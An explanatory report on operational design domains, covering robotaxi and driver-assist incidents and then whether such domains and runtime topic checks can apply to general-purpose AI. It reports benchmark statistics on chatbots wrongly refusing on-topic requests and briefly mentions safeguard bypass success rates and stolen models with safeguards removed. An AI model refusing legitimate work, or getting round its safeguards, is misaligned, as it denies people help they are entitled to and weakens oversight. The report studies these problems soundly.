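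In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks on the driver, including when drivers used automatic steering outside motorways, which they could still do. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars with the update had crashed. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

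In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigators wanted to know whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond properly. J3016 doesn't require this kind of domain monitoring at Level 2. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation into traffic violations such as driving through red lights.

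### Driverless services and unexpected conditions

Robotaxi companies enforce their limits by keeping cars inside a mapped area and, when necessary, suspending service. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning. A suspension protects cars only if the warning comes before the flooding, and a warning usually covers a whole region. If a car meets a flooded underpass on a day without a warning, its software has to determine whether the car can drive through, and a camera shows the surface of the water but not its depth.

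Five days earlier, on 20 December, a power cut across a large part of San Francisco had exposed a different weakness. Waymo cars stopped at junctions with dark traffic lights, in some cases blocking other vehicles. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed.

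The cars could handle one dark junction, but the service couldn't handle hundreds at once because too many cars asked for help. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 1,000 cars normally asks for help once every ten hours and each request takes a minute. Five people could answer nearly every request immediately. If each car instead asks every ten minutes, the 6,000 requests per hour would keep 100 people working without a pause. An ODD doesn't usually include the number of cars asking for help, but a company could add it, for example by sending cars home when the queue for remote staff gets too long.

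The school bus cases were failures in ordinary conditions. In many US states, drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop sign. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 violations that autumn, including some after a software update. Waymo recalled the software of about 3,000 cars in December, and the NTSB began an investigation in January 2026.

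The school buses were on mapped streets, during the day, in a city that Waymo had chosen to serve, so a domain monitor would not have detected a problem. The school district asked Waymo to restrict the domain by staying off the roads while buses were loading and unloading, and Waymo declined. The company would have lost a few hours of service a day, but the restriction would have worked whether or not the engineers had found the cause. Changing the software leaves the domain as it is, but makes children's safety depend on the change working.

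### A stop that made things worse

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Consultants whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic. After a frontal impact, it would have stayed where it was. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to update the software so that they would remain stationary after similar collisions.

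Pulling over is the normal way to reach a minimal risk condition, and in the simulated city street above it might well have been better than stopping in the lane. Here it was much worse, because the car had already reached a stable stop and left it after misjudging what had happened, which made pulling over seem less risky. A written rule such as "always clear the lane" or "always stop at once" would fail in one case or the other, so the system needs working perception when a fault or a crash may have damaged that perception or made the scene unfamiliar.

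### What a crash rate shows about the domain

Waymo's overall record is nevertheless good. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that its driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. IIHS counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. This matters because IIHS estimates that people fail to report half of their property-damage crashes and a third of their injury crashes, according to the trade site CBT News.

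Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, that is about 64 crashes for Waymo, compared with about 200 for human drivers. Chance could plausibly move the Waymo count by a quarter in either direction, but the difference would still be large. The sample is too small to compare deaths, since US traffic deaths occur a little more than once per 100 million miles driven.

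A company that chooses its domain can also influence its crash rate. Suppose that human drivers have 3.0 crashes per million miles in conditions that Waymo also accepts, where they do 90% of their miles, and 13.6 in conditions it avoids, such as severe storms. Their average is then 4.06, as in the study, but Waymo's crash rate is 57% lower than theirs in the conditions it accepts, not 68% lower. The study may also understate Waymo's advantage on the streets where it drove if the human total includes motorway miles, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets and Waymo carried few passengers on them in those years.

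The result may also not transfer from one place to another. Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* describes Austin as the exception in the data. Waymo opened its service to the public there only in 2025, so the Austin sample was probably small, and the difference could be due to chance. It is still a reason to check each new city separately. Electrek explains that IIHS focused on Waymo because Cruise had stopped operating in 2023 and other services had barely started. The 68% figure comes from a company that stayed in business, so it is weak evidence of how the next entrant will perform.

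The study covers driving from 2021 to 2024, before the power cut and the school bus cases. By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, more than five times the mileage IIHS analysed. Later crash data would probably still show little about those incidents, because a car that blocks a junction or passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not appear in a crash count.

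Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, as saying people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by an isolated incident or a viral video. He is largely right about deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but incidents are more informative for finding the edge of the validity envelope. A rate of 1.28 can be the average of excellent driving on most days and poor driving around school buses, and it took one video from Atlanta to reveal the problem around school buses. Regulators could learn more from crash rates broken down by condition and from counts of stops, requests for remote help and domain exits. The US federal reporting rules for automated vehicles mainly cover crashes, and IIHS wants the federal monitoring system improved even for those.

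## Can such a domain be written for general-purpose AI?

Unlike a robotaxi company, which can list the streets its cars serve, the developer of a large language model can't list the tasks its model will perform, because people use the same model to write wedding speeches, debug software and ask about chest pain. Khlaaf (2023) argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper from the security company Trail of Bits, that such systems still need an ODD.

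### The case for assessing each use

Her argument has four steps:

1. The risk from a hazard depends on how likely the hazard is and how severe its consequences are.
2. Both depend on what people use the system for.
3. A general model has so many uses that nobody can assess its risks across all of them.
4. Developers and auditors should therefore define a domain for each intended use and assess the uses one at a time.

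Suppose a model gets one fact in 200 wrong. The errors are harmless in a pub quiz. A hospital that uses the model to write 1,000 summaries a month, with ten facts each, would get about 50 errors a month, including some about drugs. The error rate is a property of the model, but a risk assessor can learn very little from it without knowing how the model will be used.

Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. No standard assessment exists for "generic" vehicles, and she thinks it would be unproductive to assume that evaluators must first work out how to test a general model on every conceivable task.

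Machine learning strengthens her case. She points out that assessors can't infer a learned model's behaviour from its design, so testing is the main evidence, and testers need to know which conditions to sample. She also warns that a system can do what its makers intended and still be unsafe. A model that writes persuasive debt-collection letters exactly as instructed may harm a vulnerable debtor, and an assessor would notice this only by looking at how the model is used.

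### Conditions or a checklist?

Khlaaf proposes five categories for describing an AI system's domain. She uses "vector" to mean the part of the system, or the way of interacting with it, through which a hazard may arise.

| Category | Some of her entries | Can a system be outside it? |
|---|---|---|
| Application | health, law, finance | yes |
| Users and agents | end user, data labeller, human reviewer | for some entries |
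| Vector | sensor, training data, interface | for some entries |
| Protected characteristics | age, language, race | for some entries |
| Assets | computing power, data, money | no |

A system designed for legal work is outside its domain when someone uses it for medical advice. But the list also includes "data labeller" and "money", which don't describe conditions a system could be used outside of. Labellers finish their work before release, and money is listed because a failure could cause financial loss.

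She illustrates the categories with a classifier that detects skin cancer in photographs. The hazard is that the training data underrepresent some groups, and the trigger is using the classifier on a patient who isn't white. The assessor fills in "human health" for the application, "end user" for users, "training data" for the vector, "race" for protected characteristics and "data" for assets. These entries describe a hazard without setting limits on where the classifier should be used.

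A developer could make race a limit by declaring that the classifier is designed only for white patients. This would be accurate, but it would deny other patients the benefit and might be unlawful. A car maker can exclude snow without wronging anybody, but the classifier's developer should collect better data instead of excluding patients.

One could defend the five categories as a taxonomy, like the tree in ISO 34503, from which a developer still has to choose values. That works for the application, although "human health" covers both a symptom diary and a dose calculator. It doesn't work for assets, where there is no value to choose. Khlaaf herself uses the categories as columns in a hazard table, and asks assessors to go through all of them and consider how they interact. Her list has 8 top-level entries for users and agents, 6 for vectors, 19 for protected characteristics and 7 for assets,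 so a single application has

8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations.

At five minutes each, that would take about 530 hours. The categories are best understood as a checklist for finding hazards. The checklist is useful because a team that thinks only about end users may forget the people a model makes decisions about. Only the application row helps much in defining a domain.

### Small domains for a check

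Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, agree that a specific use makes assessment feasible, because engineers can predict many hazards from the function and its surroundings. They add that narrowing a product can remove hazards. For example, a medical advice application does not need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons, and its designers should make that impossible.

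However, they don't think a narrow use makes the model itself trustworthy, because nobody understands well enough how it works internally. They would rather surround it with simpler, conventionally engineered guards that can override it. A guard that works everywhere is hard to build, so they suggest several, each for a "micro-ODD", a small domain in which that guard can be trusted.

Their example is a self-driving car. In traffic, a forward-looking radar that triggers emergency braking may be a sufficient guard. On a fast road, a better guard would look further ahead with cameras, interpret the images without AI, and intervene by controlling speed. Suppose, for illustration, that the radar reliably recognises a stationary vehicle only up to 40 metres ahead and that the car brakes at 8 m/s². The car needs about 4 metres to stop from 30 kilometres per hour, so the radar works well in a traffic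 jam. From 120 kilometres per hour it needs about 69 metres, so on an open motorway the radar would react too late.

A detector has to recognise which micro-ODD the car is in and select the matching guard, so engineers need strong evidence that the detector works too. Bloomfield and Rushby conjecture that its task will be fairly simple, perhaps simple enough to do without AI.

A micro-ODD is the domain of a check, so you can write one without claiming anything about what the model has learned. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the idea for vehicles, but it also seems promising for text, as the hospital example below shows.

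### Judging the use and judging the model

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Downstream safety is the traditional one, in which engineers assess a product in its context of use. Upstream safety concerns what a general model can do, such as help someone build a weapon or evade human control, mostly regardless of the application. AI companies' safety frameworks mainly take the upstream approach.

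They illustrate the downstream approach with a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on the force it uses. In a factory, the people most at risk from the same robot are probably maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

Engineers sometimes assess a component before they know where it will go. The car industry has a procedure for this, which McDermid and colleagues consider difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that car makers could install in several ways: with one for each wheel, with one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or with motors for the rear wheels only. Analysing all the possibilities was more complex than analysing one actual car. A language model can be installed in vastly more ways than a motor.

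Aviation authorities certify engines separately from the aircraft that carry them, which makes aviation a more encouraging precedent than Khlaaf's comparison suggests. But an engine has a single function, and its certificate states operating limits that an aircraft designer can use. An upstream assessment of a language model provides nothing as precise. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to bypass models' safeguards succeed in tens of percent of tests, while safety engineers often aim for at most one failure in a million operations. They argue that whether those success rates are acceptable depends on the context of use, which upstream frameworks largely leave out.

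One suggestion is to use upstream results to raise questions for the downstream analysis. If testers find that a model performs badly on data unlike its training data, an engineer adapting it for cars in France can ask what would change in Germany. Do the road signs look the same, mean the same and have the same size, so that the car detects them at the same distance? This would make upstream testing useful to people who know the application but not the model, although how to translate between upstream and downstream analysis is still a research question.

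Work since then has mostly described the difficulty. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) report in *What's Your Context* that general-purpose AI is already entering safety-critical systems, including clinical assistants and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions. They warn that its development can be too complex for established assurance methods, which are designed for specific contexts. For example, a hospital that buys access to a closed model may know almost nothing about how the model was trained, even if it knows its own wards well.

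*Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), written for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, treats a model's breadth as a barrier to assuring it for narrow, safety-critical uses. It suggests investigating small models and narrow AI, which may be easier to assure. A small model that can only summarise would have fewer ways to go wrong, but it may be worse at understanding unusual notes, so the hospital would have to compare the small and general-purpose models on its own records.

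### Conditions and permissions

An ODD states the conditions under which a system is designed to work. An AI agent, a system in which a model plans and carries out actions, also has an authorised scope, which is the set of actions, tools and targets it is permitted to use. An agent can be within one of these limits and outside the other. Suppose a hospital assistant is designed for English records and may read them but not send anything. If it emails a finished summary of an English record to a family doctor, it exceeds its authorised scope while still within its ODD. If it reads a record in Polish, it is outside its ODD even though it has permission to read records.

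Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, make a similar separation. Their ODD for agents has five dimensions:

- physical configuration, such as obstacles;
- perceptual configuration, such as visibility;
- context, such as the time of day and who is present;
- governance, such as zones where particular policies apply;
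- social and normative context, such as privacy.

A separate "autonomy envelope" sets the agent's level of autonomy, the actions and tools it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. In one example, a care-home robot has to visit three rooms. One is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit. The corridor to another is dimly lit but still inside the domain, so the robot can use it but has to move slowly.

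The separation is incomplete because the governance dimension includes authorisation rules, which are permissions. Including them may be reasonable for a robot, since a room being closed is both a fact about the building and a prohibition on entering. The position paper sketches an architecture, and estimating the probabilities it relies on remains an open problem.

Companies and legislators already publish texts that resemble a domain for general-purpose AI.

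| Text | Author | What it states | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose under the EU AI Act | provider of the system | mainly conditions | the provider and, for high-risk systems, the organisation using it |
| Usage policy | developer of the model | mainly permissions and prohibitions | customers, by contract |
| Model or system card | developer of the model | test results, known limits, intended uses | usually nobody |
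| System prompt | company that builds the product | instructions, which may include both | no person; the model usually follows it |

The intended purpose is the Act's closest concept to an ODD. The Act defines it as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. Like an ODD, it depends on what the provider declares. Advertising counts as well as the manual, so a provider can't market a system to hospitals and then disclaim medical use in the small print. But the definition doesn't require measurable limits.

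The Act has a separate category for general-purpose models, which it defines by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Their providers must document them, including their intended tasks and acceptable uses, but the category itself doesn't set a boundary on use. If a company gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose that its provider didn't intend, the company can take on the provider's legal duties. This is close to Khlaaf's proposal, since the duty to assess falls on whoever chooses the use.

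A usage policy is a poor substitute for an ODD because it usually states what people are allowed to do with a model, not where the model is reliable. A policy may ban using a model to write malware even if the model writes it well, and may permit people to ask for summaries of medical records even if the summaries are unreliable.

Model cards come closer to describing what a model can do. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers document intended purposes, types of user, expected settings and foreseeable misuse, and report risk factors in such cards. This voluntary guidance also recommends that each organisation do the risk assessments it has the best information for. By that principle, the developer would test whether the model omits facts from long documents, and the hospital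 would determine which omissions are dangerous on its wards.

A system prompt is text that a company places before the user's conversation to instruct the model. It can state a condition on the task, such as "Summarise only the attached record". It can also supply knowledge that staff take for granted. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) argues that the constraints of a field don't naturally exist in a form that AI systems can access and apply consistently, so designers have to make them explicit. For example, "MS" may mean mitral stenosis, a heart condition, on a cardiology ward and multiple sclerosis on a neurology ward. Writing this down for the model would also help the people who write the domain notice that the two wards need separate tests.

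### A hospital assistant and an open chat assistant

A discharge summary tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital, which drugs the patient is taking and what should happen next. The table describes the domain of an invented assistant that drafts such summaries. The domain is written in restrictive mode, so anything unlisted is outside it. The last column is an attempt to do the same for a general chat assistant.

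| Attribute | Discharge-summary assistant | Open chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Task | draft a summary of one patient's stay | whatever the user asks |
| Language | record and summary in English | any language |
| People concerned | adults on general medical wards, stays of 1 to 14 days | anyone |
| Input length | up to 30,000 words | up to the model's maximum |
| Sources | typed notes, test results, electronic prescription chart | anything the user types or uploads |
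| Reviewer | a doctor who treated the patient, before anyone else receives the summary | the user, or nobody |

The hospital column works much like the table for the motorway feature. The domain includes a 67-year-old who spent four days on a medical ward with pneumonia and has a 9,000-word record. It excludes children and any adult whose record contains a scanned letter in Polish. The hospital's computer system already stores age, ward and length of stay, so software can check those rows without interpreting any text.

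The sources row also excludes transcripts of recorded conversations. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, can add phrases that nobody spoke, which in medical records can produce incorrect lists of prescribed drugs. An assistant that accurately summarised such a transcript would repeat the error. Bloomfield and Rushby are more optimistic about asking a model to summarise a text it is given, since it has less opportunity to insert material from its training data, though it may still misinterpret the text.

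A summary can be wrong even if every row is satisfied. Suppose the notes show that a blood thinner was started on Monday and paused on Tuesday until a scan, and nobody restarts it. If the draft lists the drug as current, the assistant has failed inside its written domain but outside its validity envelope, like the car that mistakes shiny cracks for lane lines. The hospital could add a row that allows at most five changes to a patient's drugs during the stay. Software can count those changes in the prescription chart, and the row would probably exclude the patients with the most confusing notes.

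The reviewer row is harder to make precise. Suppose 4% of drafts contain a serious error and the doctors catch 80% of these, so 8 in 1,000 signed summaries still contain one. If the drafts are usually good, the doctors may start to skim them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a well-known problem that people tend to either ignore automation or trust it completely. If the doctors now catch only 40%, 24 in 1,000 signed summaries contain a serious error, although a doctor still reviews every summary and the row is satisfied. Requiring doctors to reread the source isn't realistic, because reading 9,000 words at 240 words a minute takes almost 38 minutes, probably longer than writing the summary by hand.

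A micro-ODD could help here. A simple program could compare every drug in the draft with the prescription chart and flag differences. Its domain would be narrower than the assistant's, covering only cases where every prescription is in the electronic chart, the names come from the hospital's standard list, and the patient didn't arrive from another hospital with a paper chart. Inside that domain, the program would flag the blood thinner. It couldn't check whether the summary gives the right reason for stopping the drug, so the doctor could concentrate on that.

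The chat assistant's column has the same headings but excludes almost nothing. It resembles Level 5 automation, but Level 5 is defined by the conditions a typically skilled human can drive in. No typically skilled human can translate Tamil, review a contract and diagnose a rash, so comparison with a human doesn't set a limit for the chat assistant.

One alternative is to describe the mixture of uses without setting a boundary. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an operational profile, a probability distribution over the tasks a model receives, to weight the model's reliability in each field. In this report's terms, the profile describes the operational domain, O, and how often each part of it occurs. Suppose an assistant has the following failure rates, which are invented for illustration.

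| Type of request | Failure rate | Share of requests | Share after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing help | 0.01% | 60% | 56% |
| General questions | 0.1% | 39% | 39% |
| Medical questions | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.065% | 0.145% |

If failures are independent, the same model has about a 52% chance of handling 1,000 requests in a row without a failure under the first mixture and about a 23% chance under the second. A profile is therefore useful for estimating how many failures to expect, but the estimate holds only while the mix of requests stays the same. The person with the medical question also can't tell from it that their request is 200 times riskier than a request for writing help.

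### When the user chooses the task

The hospital could write its domain because it chose the task, but a chat assistant's users decide what to use it for. A doctor could paste the same 9,000-word record into a chat assistant, possibly one running the same model, and ask for a summary. Nobody would have checked whether the patient's age, the sources and the reviewer met the hospital's conditions.

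Drivers also choose where to use a feature such as Autopilot, but a car can check its position on a map, and there is no comparable map of requests. The developer could list the tasks it has assessed and treat everything else as outside the domain. The assistant would then be outside its domain in most conversations, and users would soon ignore warnings about it. If the developer instead listed excluded tasks and treated everything else as inside the domain, it would be claiming that the assistant is designed for tasks nobody has considered.

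The objection therefore rules out an ODD for an open assistant, but not Khlaaf's proposal, which is to assess each intended use. The interface also matters. If the hospital's product has only a button that drafts a summary, its task can't change. Once someone adds a text box, a nurse will eventually ask whether a patient can have ibuprofen, and the task row will no longer describe what the product does.

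### Hazards that don't depend on the use

An ODD for a hospital assistant would be little help if someone stole the model behind it, because the thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for anything, regardless of the written conditions. An ODD would also do little to stop someone who wants help with a biological weapon, since they have no reason to respect the model's intended purpose.

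McDermid and colleagues compare such dangers to what aviation engineers call particular risks, where one failure has far-reaching consequences. For example, when an engine breaks apart, its fragments may cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. McDermid and colleagues think national AI regulators could focus on such risks, while existing regulators for shipping or medicine deal with AI uses in their own fields.

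One of their examples is the simultaneous failure of booking systems for every form of transport. Suppose the systems for trains, planes and ferries each fail on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three fail on the same day once in a billion days. If all three run on the same model and every failure comes from that model, all three fail together once in 1,000 days. Assessing each system separately would give the same acceptable failure rate in both cases.

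Context still matters for some of these hazards. McDermid and colleagues point out that a model's ability to acquire computing resources could be harmless apart from the cost if it used them to draw cats, or beneficial if it used them to search for signs of cancer. But a developer has to consider the harmful case before release, without knowing who will use the model. Developers therefore have to assess most hazards use by use, but that is not enough for a few of the worst, which require limits on the model's capabilities or on access to it.

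### Conditions that depend on meaning

A driving domain can limit rain in millimetres per hour, but there is no unit for measuring whether a question is medical. Someone might write, "My chest felt tight after the run, help me write a funny message to my coach." This could count as a writing task or as a possible heart problem, and its length and language don't help decide which.

Driving domains also contain categories, such as "motorway", but a highway authority decides which roads are motorways and puts up signs. Nobody has labelled the messages people will type. A developer could train a classifier to label them, but the classifier would have its own errors and its own domain.

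Even a correct label may not be enough. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) describes a way to turn existing safety tests into pairs, where the second version of each scenario adds an update that changes which action is right. It combines the scores for the two versions using the harmonic mean, which penalises a large gap. A model that scores 90% on the original versions and 50% on the changed ones would get 64%, compared with a simple average of 70%. The topic, the language and almost all the words are the same in both versions, so a domain defined by those attributes would include both or neither.

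A developer could convert text into long lists of numbers that place similar passages close together. They could then draw a boundary around the numbers for tested requests, much as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* does for aircraft. But a doctor couldn't understand that boundary, and two versions of a scenario that differ by one sentence might lie close together yet require opposite actions.

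The rows that worked for the hospital avoid the problem because they describe the circumstances around the text: the ward, the patient's age, the documents used and who reviews the draft. Whether the notes contradict each other depends on their meaning, which the domain can cover only through proxies such as the number of drug changes. A written domain is therefore less useful for deciding when to rely on an application the more its failures depend on what the text means.

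## Do runtime domain checks carry over to general-purpose AI?

On the road, runtime domain checks are most useful when five conditions hold:

1. The boundary is measurable. A car can compare its own speed with a limit of 60 kilometres per hour.
2. The measurement doesn't depend on the component in doubt. Satellite positioning can show that a car has left the motorway even if its camera software is wrong about the road.
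3. The system detects exits in time. With a map, a car can request a handover a kilometre before a tunnel.
4. A safe fallback exists. On most motorways, the car can stop on the hard shoulder.
5. The system doesn't itself act to cross the boundary. Fog may drift over the road, but a traffic-jam feature has no reason to go looking for it.

The table applies these conditions to three invented systems. The chatbot books appointments for a clinic and should do nothing else. The open assistant answers whatever people ask. The agent pays a company's invoices, using its email, accounting software and bank account.

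| Condition | Booking chatbot | Open assistant | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable boundary | roughly, by topic | no, since it excludes almost nothing | yes for amounts and payees, often no for purposes |
| Independent measurement | yes, with a separate filter | only for narrow checks | yes, where other software enforces permissions |
| Timely detection | yes, before the reply appears | only if something flags the wrong answer | only if the check comes before the action |
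| Safe fallback | yes, refuse and give the clinic's phone number | refuse, but the user may lose useful help | depends on how much of the task is done |
| Doesn't act to cross | yes, it only writes replies | mostly, since users choose the topics | no |

### Measuring whether a request is on topic

The booking chatbot needs a way to recognise requests that have nothing to do with appointments. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built such a gate using only examples of in-scope text:

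1. They run the examples through a language model and record its internal values after each layer of the network.
2. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, converts these values into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can describe many of the features in words, such as "terms related to business acquisitions".
3. For each layer, they discard features that are active in most kinds of text and keep the ten strongest of the rest.
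4. They count which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next.
5. For a new request, they calculate how unusual its sequence of features is, and reject it if the score is above a threshold.

They compared this with an established method, the likelihood ratio, which needs a copy of the model further trained on in-scope text. It measures how much more probable a request is under the copy than under the original. The table shows the percentage of in-scope texts that each method wrongly rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of out-of-scope texts. Both methods use Gemma 2, an open model from Google, in versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

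| In scope | Out of scope | Features, 2B | Features, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | short film-review sentences | 11.0 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Newsgroup posts | full film reviews | 62.4 | 33.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Five kinds of request about music, books and films | weather, restaurant bookings | 15.3 | 31.5 | 15.3 | 8.7 |
| 150 kinds of request, from banking to car repair | requests of other kinds | 83.3 | 48.3 | 56.1 | 64.4 |

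The likelihood ratio almost perfectly separates newsgroup posts from film reviews. The last row is closest to a real assistant with many functions, and every method there rejects about half or more of the legitimate requests. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute their method's failure to features that are coarser than the list of tasks, so that different requests activate mostly the same features.

It is sometimes unclear whether the gate has made an error. In one test, it was meant to accept business news and reject science and technology news. The technology articles it accepted most confidently were mainly about company finances, such as a rise in Intel's profits, and two editors might disagree about where to file them. The clinic would have the same trouble with a patient who asks whether to take her inhaler before Thursday's breathing test, which is both an appointment question and a medical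 one. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that "out of distribution" is less clear-cut for language than in other areas of machine learning, partly because it's difficult to define a natural statistical model of language.

A gate could instead check whether a request is typical. For *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected about 40,000 harmless prompts and used three small text-encoding models to turn each into a list of numbers. Their detector flags a new prompt if its numbers place it in an unusual position relative to the harmless ones, and it needs no harmful examples for training. When set to catch 95% of the offensive texts in two benchmarks, it wrongly flagged 2.0% and 3.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for the best competing method.

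These results probably overstate how well the detector works. The offensive texts were tweets, while the harmless prompts came from collections of instructions written for chatbots, so the detector may partly have been distinguishing tweets from instructions. Harmless requests that look harmful are a more relevant test of wrongful refusals, and on these Ganguly and colleagues report 75% fewer refusals than with traditional methods.

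The design satisfies two of the five conditions. The encoders are separate from the model that answers, so a mistake in that model doesn't automatically make the check pass. The check is also fast enough to cut off a bad answer part-way through. Ganguly and colleagues ran it every 20 tokens (word fragments) while the model was writing, which added less than 6% to the computing time.

### Chatbots that check their own limits

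Many companies use no separate gate. They describe the chatbot's job in the system prompt and rely on the model to refuse everything else, so the model whose reliability is in doubt also decides which questions it should answer. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with 21 single-purpose chatbots, including a bank's helper and a medical scheduler. Each chatbot's system prompt listed what it should and shouldn't do and gave examples of correct refusals. In English, each chatbot received 50 questions that belonged to its job and 3,351 that didn't, the latter taken from a large set of exam questions in many subjects.

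Across the open-weight models, the chatbots answered about 92% of the questions they should have answered and refused about 64% of those they shouldn't. The paper's introduction says only 12% of off-topic questions got through, which is hard to reconcile with the 64% refusal rate. The closed models varied a great deal.

| Model | On-topic questions answered | Off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|
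| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |

The last two models fail in opposite ways. GPT-4o mini turned away more than a third of the people it was supposed to help, while Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly turned anyone away, even when it should have. A developer who measured only one kind of error would have approved one of them. The best models of 2025 did well on both measures, and newer ones may do better still, but a physics exam question is easy for a medical scheduling chatbot to recognize as off-topic. When the researchers reworded the off-topic questions to resemble the chatbot's own subject, the open models refused fewer than half on average, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still refused more than 95%.

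Reasoning didn't reliably help. On average, seven Qwen-3 models refused 70% of the plain off-topic questions when answering directly and 50% after reasoning step by step, although two of the seven refused more of them after reasoning.

Lei and colleagues also tried to tighten the limits by adding a reminder of the system prompt after each user message. For Llama-3.3 70B, the reminder raised refusals of plain off-topic questions from 70% to 98%, and the chatbots still answered 98% of on-topic ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused every plain off-topic question and far more of the reworded ones, but the share of on-topic questions it answered fell from 97% to 57%. An operator worried about deliberate misuse might accept that drop, but the clinic's patients probably wouldn't. Wrongful refusals also depended on the language. In Hindi, the reminder cut the share of on-topic questions that one Mistral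 model answered from 67% to 19%.

Shaheen and Mendelson warn that a gate may wrongly refuse some groups of users more often than others. If a clinic tests its chatbot only in English, for example, the service could work for most patients but turn away Hindi speakers.

### One request in 10,000

GPT-5's results are slightly better than the 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity in the earlier example of a car's domain monitor. Suppose a check with those two figures screens a million requests, of which one in 10,000 is out of scope:

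- 100 requests are out of scope, and the check refuses 95 of them;
- 999,900 are in scope, and the check refuses 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 refusals, or 0.94%, are correct. With the figures for Claude Opus 4.1, which wrongly refused two of 1,050 questions, about 5% would be correct. The best result in the last row of Shaheen and Mendelson's table is a gate that wrongly rejects 48% of legitimate requests. It would reject about 482,000 legitimate requests to catch the same 95 that should be refused.

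A rate of one out-of-scope request in 10,000 is plausible for a tool that trained staff use for a single job, or for an open assistant that excludes only one rare kind of request. Members of the public go off topic much more often. If one message in 20 to the clinic's chatbot is out of scope, 83% of its refusals are correct. Domain checks therefore work best on systems whose users often make out-of-scope requests, and a small pilot can show whether a given chatbot's users do.

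A wrongful refusal also usually does less harm than an unnecessary stop on a motorway. If one request in 10,000 is out of scope, the check makes about 105 wrongful refusals for each correct one, so refusing is worthwhile only if answering an out-of-scope request does more than about 105 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That may well be true when a wrongful refusal means a patient has to phone the clinic, but it's less likely when someone with chest pain gets no answer from an open assistant.

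A second check on the refused requests would help. If it had the same accuracy as the first and its errors were independent, about 47% of the requests that both checks refused would be out of scope, and the two checks would still catch 90 of the 100 out-of-scope requests. Independent errors are hard to get, though. Lei and colleagues found that a model that has wrongly answered one question often becomes less likely to refuse the next, so asking the same model twice in one conversation doesn't provide two independent checks.

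### Abstention as a substitute for a domain

A general-purpose assistant has no list of topics to check, but it could still decline questions it can't answer reliably, which researchers call abstention. Deciding when to abstain means judging whether the model would answer correctly, so the check is against the validity envelope instead of the written domain.

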